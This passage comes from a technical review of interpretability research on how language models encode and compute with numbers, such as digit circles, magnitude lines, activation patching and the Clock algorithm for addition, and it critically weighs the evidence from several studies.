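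Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts didn't work on ordinary sentences. Layer-by-layer results from a single fixed prompt, such as Zhu and colleagues', may therefore apply less well to other kinds of text.

Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers of language models rotate this vector by close to 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotate it by small and similar angles.

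Small changes to the direction of a model's internal state add up slowly across layers. Suppose each of ten layers adds a vector a fifth as long as the original state, at right angles to it and to the other additions. Together they turn the state by only 32 degrees, and the original vector is still its largest component. A probe trained on the state before these layers therefore has a good chance of working after them.

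The state can turn by almost 90 degrees without losing the embedding vector. If the first block adds a vector ten times as long as the embedding vector and at right angles to it, the state turns by 84 degrees but still contains the embedding vector in full. A probe trained on the embedding output may fail anyway, because the added vector also changes the state along the directions the probe reads.

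Part of the drop at the last layer could come from software. The widely used Hugging Face library stores the last hidden state of Llama-type models only after a final normalisation step, which rescales the state's entries by different amounts. Cacioli used this library and found that in Qwen 2.5 7B the correlation with logarithmic distance jumped to 0.89 in the last layer, after reaching at most 0.79 in earlier layers. Cacioli treats the jump as a probable artefact.

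Within a block, the encoding is less stable. Štefánik and colleagues applied their probe separately to the parts of Llama 3.2 1B's blocks. The attention output had largely lost the wave pattern, and the MLP restored much of it. They conclude that the consistency between layers comes mainly from the residual stream, which carries the earlier encoding past attention and the MLP.

### What the first block may add

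Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on additions such as 47 + 12. They ran the model with a different first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted helix for 47, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer, 59. The replacement raised the score much more after the first block than at the embedding output.

This shows only that the helix works less well as a replacement for the real hidden state at the embedding output, so the number could still be present there.

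One possible reason is that the first block gathers the number into fewer waves. That would match the difference Štefánik and colleagues found, in other models, between the first layer and the middle ones. If so, a helix with only four periods would miss much of the embedding output, and adding periods at that stage should narrow the gap.

The test itself could also exaggerate the change. In training, the first block receives only vectors from a fixed table. A fitted helix only approximates the right vector, and the first block may handle approximations badly. To see how much of the change comes from this, one could compare how accurately the helix fits the hidden states before and after the block, without running the model any further.

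The input to the block's MLP depends largely on the token, so for single-token numbers the MLP can act as a second lookup table that adds a new vector for each number. These vectors could strengthen the existing waves or introduce a direction for size. Attention can add context, for example by marking "512" as the end of a longer number when it follows "137".

Štefánik and colleagues instead suggest that results are weaker at the first layer because the first and last layers encode numbers in features shared with ordinary language, which makes the numbers hard to recover from natural text. This can't be right if their first layer is the embedding output, because a token's embedding is the same in every text. It probably is, since they count 17 layers in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 blocks. Kadlčík and colleagues had also read numbers almost perfectly from the same model's embedding table with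 an earlier sinusoidal probe. A more likely cause is the training of the newer probes, which penalises waves with large amplitudes and so encourages a probe to rely on only a few waves.

A few blocks later, the digits also show up in the overall layout of the hidden states. Levy and Geva took the hidden states for 0 to 999 after layer 5 of Llama 3 8B and averaged them by tens digit, which cancels the otherwise dominant differences between hundreds digits. The ten averages formed a circular pattern. A linear magnitude line would have put them in a short row, since the average number in each group rises only from 454.5 to 544.5. But a smooth wave with period 100 would produce the same circle as a true tens digit.

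### At what depth do number lines appear?

The two studies that found logarithmic spacing place it at different depths. *Number Representations in LLMs* finds its main PCA line in the first quarter of the network in five of six models, between layers 1 and 8, and at layer 18 of 36 in the sixth, GPT-2 Large. The lines fitted to the numbers' values are at similar depths, at layers 1 to 7 in the five models and layer 17 in GPT-2 Large.

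Cacioli found the opposite trend. The match with logarithmic distance was only modest in early layers, such as layer 5 of Llama 3 8B. It was strongest at layer 23 in Llama 3 8B and layer 22 in Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 blocks.

These results can both be right because they come from different measurements. AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the layer where a single direction explains the largest share of the variance. That share can fall in later layers because the model adds other information, even if the line stays intact. They caution that other layers with similar shares may show similar trends. They also recorded the state at the equals sign after the number, whereas Cacioli recorded it at the number's last token.

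If the line reflected only length, we would also expect it to appear early at the equals sign. To encode the value there by layer 3, Mistral 7B would have to assemble the digits and pass the result to the next position within those layers. The number's token count is easier to obtain, and Zhu and colleagues' plots suggest that length becomes readable first. This strengthens the earlier worry about these lines, at least for models in which they appear within the first three layers.

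The late peak that Cacioli found is harder to explain by slow assembly of numbers from multiple tokens. The pattern peaks at almost the same depth in Llama 3 and Mistral, even though Llama 3 has single tokens for 25 of the 26 numbers in the study and Mistral must combine tokens for every number from 10 up.

Numbers that a model recalls can appear in much later layers than numbers it reads. When AlQuabeh and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for celebrities' birth years, the best magnitude line at the question mark was in layer 29 of 32. For populations, it was in layer 9, though the order was less reliable.

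### Comparisons and answers

Results that depend on two numbers also appear in later layers. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes needed deeper layers to identify the larger of two numbers than to read the size of each.

Štefánik and colleagues measured how far the arithmetic answer decoded at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B was from the correct one. The average error shrank gradually with depth for all four basic operations, although some layers increased it. In more than 10 percent of division cases, the fifth layer lost a correct result that could be decoded one layer earlier.

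The average error could fall gradually across layers either because the model refines each answer gradually or because each answer becomes readable in a single step, at a different layer for each problem. Following individual problems through the layers would distinguish the two.

### What is readable at each depth

In the table below, "early" means roughly the first five blocks and "late" means the last few. "All digits" means a separate readout for each digit, and "exact value" means a single probe for the whole integer. "Implied" means the property follows from another successful readout. The table omits the results for six-token numbers because they are for the last token, with no layer specified.

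| Property | Kind of number | Embedding output | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit | Single-token | Yes, almost perfectly in large pretrained models | Implied by exact value | Implied by exact value | Implied by exact value |
| Units digit | Multi-token | Yes, from the last token itself | Yes, by layer 5 in Gemma 2 2B | Yes, almost perfectly | Untested separately |
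| All digits | Single-token | Implied by exact value; separate readings untested | Yes from about layer 3, in a test that includes two-token numbers | Yes, in the same test | Untested separately |
| All digits | Multi-token | Impossible | Poor at first, good from about layer 3 for numbers up to 2,000 | Yes up to 2,000; untested for much longer numbers | Untested separately |
| Exact value | Single-token | Yes in most models | Yes in most models | Yes, and probes transfer between layers | Yes, but less accurate at the last layer |
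| Exact value | Multi-token | Impossible | Implied by all digits up to 2,000; otherwise untested | Implied by all digits up to 2,000; otherwise untested | Untested |
| Approximate magnitude | Single-token | Implied by exact value; magnitude line untested | Nearly straight line in GPT-J for 0 to 99; modest logarithmic pattern in Llama 3 8B | Logarithmic distances, clearest at layer 23 of Llama 3 8B | Distances still logarithmic |
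| Approximate magnitude | Multi-token | Impossible | Mostly length after the first block of Llama 2 7B | Close to the true value in Llama 2 7B | Noisy in Llama 2 7B; distances still logarithmic in Mistral 7B |

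## Which encoding do models use when they calculate or compare?

Both a number's digits and its size can be readable from a model's hidden states at some layer without affecting the model's answer. Researchers have edited hidden states to test which of the two affects the answer, and the results differ by task. When models add numbers, edits to digits and periodic features change the answer much more precisely than edits to a magnitude line. When models compare numbers, a single magnitude direction for each number is enough to control the answer, at least in one recent model.

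### Shifting one digit by five

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which the model normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3 they reversed the part of the hidden state that holds one digit's circle, which should shift that digit by five. They chose layer 3 because the probes already worked well there, and because they expected that the number had not yet reached the position where the model writes its answer.

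They did this for every number from 0 to 999 and each of its digits. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds digit, 10 percent for the tens and 15 percent for the units. A random number would match 0.1 percent of the time. In 47, 50 and 50 percent of cases, respectively, the answer was at least close, which means that it missed by no more than one step of the edited digit. (The paper's definition seems to exclude misses of exactly one step, but for the units digit "close" would then be the same as "exact".)

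A close answer is much less likely by chance for some digits than for others. If the intended number is 875, every answer from 775 to 975 counts as close for a hundreds edit, and a random number would fall in that range a fifth of the time. For a units edit, only three numbers count as close, so a 50 percent rate of close answers is far above chance.

Levy and Geva also had to make the edit very large. They multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The resulting state is far from anything the model produces by itself, which could explain some of the failures. They also suggest that the model may hold a second encoding of the number, or that some of the information may have moved elsewhere before layer 3.

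A second encoding could explain why so many answers are close but not exact. Shifting a digit by five always changes its parity. If the model also has a separate feature for whether the digit is odd, as the waves with period 2 suggest for the units digit, the edit would leave that feature unchanged. An edit that turns a 7 into a 2 would then conflict with a feature that still indicates an odd digit, and the odd digits nearest to 2 are 1 and 3. Counting how many near misses kept the original digit's parity would test this.

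For comparison, Levy and Geva moved the state along a linear probe's direction by the amount that should produce a specific number. The model gave that exact number less than 1 percent of the time, so the digit circles carry exact information that the linear probe's direction doesn't. But counting only exact matches is an unfair test of the magnitude line, because even a model that uses one would rarely hit the exact integer if its scale is only accurate to a few percent. Levy and Geva don't report how often the linear edit gave close answers, and they describe tuning the strength only for the circular edit.

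### Patching the digits of 5678

Zhu and colleagues used activation patching on Mistral 7B, which tokenizes numbers digit by digit. They ran the model on 9999 + 1234 and stored the hidden states at the digits of the first number. Then they ran it on 5678 + 1234 and, at layer 8, replaced the hidden state at one digit with the stored one.

| Digit whose state they replaced | Model's answer | Sum that gives this answer |
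|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

Each replacement changes the sum by exactly the difference in that digit times its place value, and the four changes add up to the effect of replacing all four states.

The row for the 8 is the most informative because the stored state at that position comes from a run in which the model had already processed all of 9999, and a probe can estimate the whole value from such states. If the model added numbers using the value assembled at the last digit, this replacement should have moved the answer close to 11233, but the answer changed by only 1. In this example, then, the model takes each digit from its own position and does not use the assembled value for addition.

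This result comes from one sum at one layer. Averages over many sums also show earlier digits having a larger effect. In early layers, though, the last digit affects the answer more than expected, and Zhu and colleagues don't know why. The experiment is also weak evidence for their inference that the model assembles the value from scratch at each position, because the later positions may have finished assembling their values before layer 8.

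The patches also show when the model collects its inputs. Up to about layer 14, replacing the states at the digits changes the answer a great deal, while replacing the state at the end of the prompt changes it little. After layer 20, the reverse is true. Editing the state at a number's own position in late layers is therefore too late to affect the sum, even if a probe can still read the number clearly there.

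### Why "a larger answer" is a weaker test

Zhu and colleagues also tested the magnitude direction itself. In six consecutive layers, they added a vector along the direction their probe uses to read the answer, first at the end of the prompt and then at every token the model wrote. They counted the edit as a success if the answer became larger. The best success rate was 73 percent, for layers 14 to 19, far above the rate for a control in which they pushed the state along its own direction.

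This figure measures something different from Levy and Geva's much lower 10 to 15 percent. About half of all possible wrong answers are larger than the right one, so an edit that merely scrambled the answer would often succeed by Zhu and colleagues' standard, but it would have to produce one specific number out of a thousand to succeed by Levy and Geva's.

A larger answer also doesn't show which encoding the model used, because raising any digit or adding another digit makes a number larger. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the edit changed the answer to 2936 + 3519 from 6455 to 12515, which is nearly twice as large and one digit longer. The edit could have changed the model's estimate of the answer's size, or it could have changed the answer's length or first digit. Mistral writes its answer one digit at a time, so a different first digit is enough to change the digits that follow.

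A push in the opposite direction made answers smaller, with a similar pattern of success across layers. So the direction is related to size, at least in the middle layers, and pushing along it doesn't just scramble the answer. The same push in the first layers produced gibberish, and in layers 25 to 30 it left the answer at 6455.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the stricter test, moving the state by the amount they calculated would make the probe read a chosen new value. The model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that adding a vector takes the state out of the region the model can interpret, and that one would have to rotate the state instead. Another possibility is that the probe found a direction that carries the number's size but that the model hardly uses. The strong push may have worked because it was large enough to also move the state along directions the model does use.

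### Which parts of the state matter for addition?

Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this problem with the test described earlier. They replaced a number's whole hidden state in GPT-J with a reconstruction and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and used the best layer for each method.

They compared the real state and four reconstructions of it. The first uses the helix described earlier, with its line and four circles, and the second uses only the circles. The third is a ninth-degree polynomial in the number, which can describe almost any smooth curve and so can fit a magnitude line whatever its spacing. The fourth keeps the nine strongest PCA directions.

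| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| Subtraction, a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

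For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the real state, the circles alone 82 percent and the polynomial 37 percent, so a smooth scale of size is not enough. Size may still matter even though the circles do well without the line, because the slowest circle also encodes it. That circle has period 100 and the numbers here run from 0 to 99, so it goes round only once and by itself gives each number's rough size. A polynomial of this degree can imitate that one slow turn quite well, but it can't imitate the fast circles, with periods 2, 5 and 10, so these must account for most of its deficit.

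On integer division, however, the polynomial scores 4.55, the same as the helix. This makes sense because a fairly good estimate of the size would usually be enough to get the right answer. For example, 45 through 49 all give 9 when divided by 5 and rounded down. The best encoding therefore depends on how much precision the task requires.

The score measures how much the correct answer gains but doesn't compare it with its neighbours. A reconstruction that raised the scores of 58, 59 and 60 equally would do well on it without helping the model pick the right one. If this affects the addition row at all, it makes the polynomial look better than it should.

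In three of the tasks (division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0), PCA with the same number of directions does better than the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that numbers have structure the helix leaves out. Solving the equation only requires the model to repeat a number, much like Levy and Geva's "375 + 0", and the helix recovers just 68 percent of the effect on that task.

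They also tested whether GPT-J needs the helix for addition. Removing only the helix's directions from the state hurt addition about as much as removing the entire state. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the helix than showing that the helix can control the answer, because it makes it unlikely that the same position holds a second copy of the number that the model could use instead.

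### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. For 47 + 12, the number 47 is at 252 degrees on the period-10 circle and 12 is at 72 degrees. The angles add up to 324 degrees, the position of 9. On the period-100 circle, 169.2 and 43.2 degrees add up to 212.4 degrees, the position of 59.

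This method needs no separate step for carrying. For 47 + 15, the fast circle gives a last digit of 2 and the slow circle gives a position near 62, and together these give 62. The slow circle doesn't have to be very precise, because numbers ending in 2 are 36 degrees apart on it. It repeats every 100, so it can't distinguish 22 from 122, but even a rough magnitude line can.

In GPT-J, the calculation has three stages after the model has encoded the inputs:

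1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this division of labour. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly carry the inputs, five write the sum to the output, and four do some of both. At some layers, replacing the state at the last position with a nine-value helix for the sum works better than keeping the 27 strongest PCA directions.

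The middle stage remains a conjecture. Attention can add the vectors for 47 and 12, which is all that a magnitude line requires, because positions on a line simply add up. Angles don't work that way. To turn one circle by the angle of another, the model has to multiply their coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs compute something equivalent, but they could not isolate the calculation. Their evidence is mostly about how the model encodes the inputs and the sum, so it would also fit any other method that starts and ends with a helix.

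The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models, which got 98 percent of the sums right, compared with 80.5 percent for GPT-J. A helix for the sum describes Llama's last position less well, and they think it may use other methods too. The carry experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, in which the answer shifted from 578 towards 572, suggests that Llama 3 8B may also use other methods. If the model had combined a rough size of 578 with a final 2, the answer should have shifted towards 582, which is closer to 578. The result fits better with a separately encoded tens digit that the edit didn't change.

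### Would a line be precise enough?

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model would turn circles, even though adding positions on a line is easier, because the line is noisy. They base this on the estimate described earlier, in which adding along GPT-J's best line gives the right sum less than 20 percent of the time. They counted a sum as right if the two positions added up to a point closer to the correct answer's position than to any other answer's.

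That figure is about what one would expect from the line's error on single numbers. The typical error is 1.6 for one number and about 2.2 for the sum of two. If these errors are normally distributed, the estimated sum falls within 0.5 of the correct sum 18 percent of the time.

But this estimate applies only to GPT-J's line, and a model that relied on a line might learn a better one. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on additions of numbers up to 260. The model developed no periodic features and often missed by one, as expected if it only tracked size, but it still got 94.4 percent of the test sums right. The pretrained version, after further training on the same task, got 99.7 percent. So size alone can be precise enough for most small sums if a model trains only on addition, and periodic features remove most of the remaining errors.

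### Filtering out slow and fast waves

The clearest early evidence that a model uses both rough size and exact remainders comes from a pretrained GPT-2 XL. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues measured what each attention and MLP module adds to the scores of the possible answers and split these contributions into waves. They then removed either the slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, or the fast ones, and retested the model.

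| Modules | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The slow waves come mainly from the MLPs and the fast waves mainly from attention. Without the slow waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, with the units digit still correct. Without the fast waves from attention, the answers were off by less than 6. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because general damage to the model wouldn't produce two such different kinds of error.

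However, the cut at period 10 groups the tens digit with the rough size, because waves with periods 20, 50 and 100 all count as slow. The filters therefore show that the model treats the units digit separately from the rest of the number, but they do not show whether the rest is encoded as a magnitude line or as more digits. They also act on how the model writes its answer, not on how it encodes the numbers it reads.

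In a separate experiment on the input side, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition. Trained entirely from scratch, the model reached only 54 percent accuracy. When they gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100 percent in all five runs. The pretrained embedding table therefore contains something that makes addition much easier to learn. The periodic features are an obvious candidate, but the experiment transferred the whole table, so something else in it could be responsible.

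### Comparing numbers with one direction each

Comparison needs less precision than addition, and a magnitude line works much better for it. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the maximum of two numbers and traced the calculation from the inputs to the answer.

The state at the first number lies on a curve, but one straight direction through it, at layer 13, is enough to control the comparison. A single attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second and places it along a new direction, v₁. The second number's size is already there along another direction, v₂, nearly at right angles to it. The relevant part of the state is then

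v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and f₁ and f₂ are functions that need not be linear. On this plane, a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Moving the state around on the plane changes the model's answer as predicted, although the plane covers just two of 3,584 dimensions.

The model derives the result from this plane partly through neurons in its MLPs. Six important neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges, for example by comparing the numbers only when both are small. Six more in layer 15 combine these partial results into a result for the whole range. When Hindupur and colleagues held these 12 neurons fixed, edits on the plane lost much of their effect.

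The verdict records the position of the larger number, not its value. In one example, copying the internal state from a question about 60 and 10 into a question about 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, not 60. The copied state apparently indicated that the first number was larger, and the model then retrieved the first number from the new question. Qwen writes numbers digit by digit, so it must get the digits of its answer from somewhere other than this verdict. The model can therefore use size to choose a number and digits to write it when answering a single question.

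When the model compares three numbers, it seems to store, at the second and third numbers, whether that number is the largest so far. A later attention head uses this to find the largest of the three.

The main tests leave a gap in the argument for a magnitude line because they can't distinguish a direction that orders numbers by size from one that orders them by their tens digit. All of them used two-digit numbers with different first digits, at least 10 apart, so the tens digit alone decides each comparison. Testing for the difference would require pairs with the same tens digit, such as 41 and 47. Hindupur and colleagues chose different first digits so that they could see the effect of an edit in the first token of the answer.

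They also caution that their edits show what is sufficient to change the answer, and that the model may have other ways to compare numbers. They found some of the directions by searching for whatever changes the output most reliably, which can turn up shortcuts that the model doesn't normally use. The attention head and the neurons are separate evidence that makes it less likely that these directions are such shortcuts.

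Sasaki and colleagues made similar edits for quantities with units. They identified parts of the hidden state that track the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, and shifting either part moved the model's answer in the corresponding direction. This suggests that the model actually uses the two differences that predict its answers.

These results seem to conflict with Levy and Geva's finding that Llama 3 8B does no better when two numbers differ in the hundreds than when they differ in the units. Both results may hold, since the models and prompts differ. A usable magnitude direction also doesn't guarantee good answers. In Yuchi and colleagues' tests with mixed notations, probes did better than the models' own answers.

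### Do models compare by ratio?

If a model compares numbers on a logarithmic line with constant noise, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between them. Cacioli tested this in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* by asking models which of two quantities written in different formats is larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3.

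| Model | Accuracy | What predicts accuracy better | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 78.5% | Ratio | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 83.9% | Ratio | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.8% | Absolute difference | 0.53 |

The Weber fraction is the relative difference needed to tell two quantities apart. The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen seem to fall within the human range, but the estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

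Llama's accuracy also follows a different curve from a person's. It rises from 75 percent at a ratio of 1.05 to 89 percent at a ratio of 3. If Llama compared numbers on a noisy logarithmic line and was right 75 percent of the time when they differed by 20 percent, its accuracy would be about 57 percent at the smallest ratio and almost 100 percent at the largest. The ratio does affect accuracy, but a single noisy scale doesn't explain these results. Llama may convert many of the expressions exactly and fail on others for reasons unrelated to size, such as misunderstanding "dozen".

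All three models have similar logarithmic geometry, so Cacioli attributes Mistral's different behaviour to how it uses its number line. The paper supports this with a control that used ordinary numerals, in which Llama and Qwen were right 99.9 percent of the time while Mistral scored 50 percent because it kept choosing the same position. But Mistral got three quarters of the harder questions right in the same format, and in another of the paper's experiments, which used differently worded questions about numerals, Llama and Mistral were both right more than 97 percent of the time. Mistral can evidently compare numerals, and its failure in the control looks like a problem with the prompt.

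Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when comparing durations or distances, even though their hidden states also place these on logarithmic scales. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the quantities.

### Edits along a direction fitted to 26 numbers

Cacioli also tried to influence comparisons in Llama and Mistral by moving hidden states along a magnitude direction. The planned version of this experiment failed because it used ordinary numerals, which the models compared so reliably that small edits could not change their answers. Cacioli then repeated it with the mixed formats and compared each edit with edits along ten random directions.

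In Llama, an edit at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a random edit. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry is clearest, an edit had hardly more effect than a random one, though the paper gives this effect as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 points in another. In Mistral, the change was 1.1 points at layer 13 and 0.1 points at layer 22. Cacioli did not run the experiment on Qwen.

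Cacioli concludes that models use magnitude in early layers, and that the well-ordered geometry of later layers plays no part in comparison. The main weakness is that the edited direction may not be the one the model uses. It comes from the linear probe for log x described earlier, which was fitted to just 26 numbers. Because the hidden states have 4,096 entries, countless directions fit those numbers perfectly. The probe's direction roughly agrees with the main direction of variation among the 26 numbers, but that doesn't show that the model uses this exact direction. An edit along a slightly wrong direction would have little effect even if the model used magnitude heavily.

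The late-layer result may also have a simpler explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' addition experiments, the states at the numbers' positions stop affecting the answer after the middle of the network. In Hindupur and colleagues' comparisons, the model copies the first number elsewhere in layer 14 of 28. If Cacioli edited the states at the numbers' positions, an edit at layer 23 of 32 would come after the model had already copied the information from those positions. The clear geometry there would then no longer affect the comparison, but the model could still have used the same number line a few layers earlier.

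### Correcting wrong answers

Two teams tested whether cleaner number vectors lead to fewer mistakes. Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe misread four numbers in the smallest Llama 3 model (0, 4, 977 and 999). The team kept the probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of these numbers until it read them correctly. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent in additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent in multiplications.

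So the format that the probe detects affects the model, at least a little. Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of the experiment anecdotal. A useful control would be to adjust the vectors of numbers that the probe already reads correctly and check whether that helps. The result isn't evidence for digits over magnitude, since a vector that fits the wave pattern better encodes both more precisely.

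Štefánik and colleagues intervened later in the calculation. They trained probes to read its result from the upper layers. For each integer from 0 to 999, they constructed an artificial state that the probes read as that integer. Whenever one of three models was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its actual state with the artificial state for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of the errors in multiplication and up to 42 percent in division.

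These are the best figures obtained after tuning the strength of the mixture separately for each layer and operation. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't make a model better at arithmetic. It tests whether the later layers can use an answer in the probe's format, and in a good share of cases they can. But most of the errors remained even when the right answer was supplied this way. The artificial states contain only the information the probe detects, and the models seem to need more than that to write the number.
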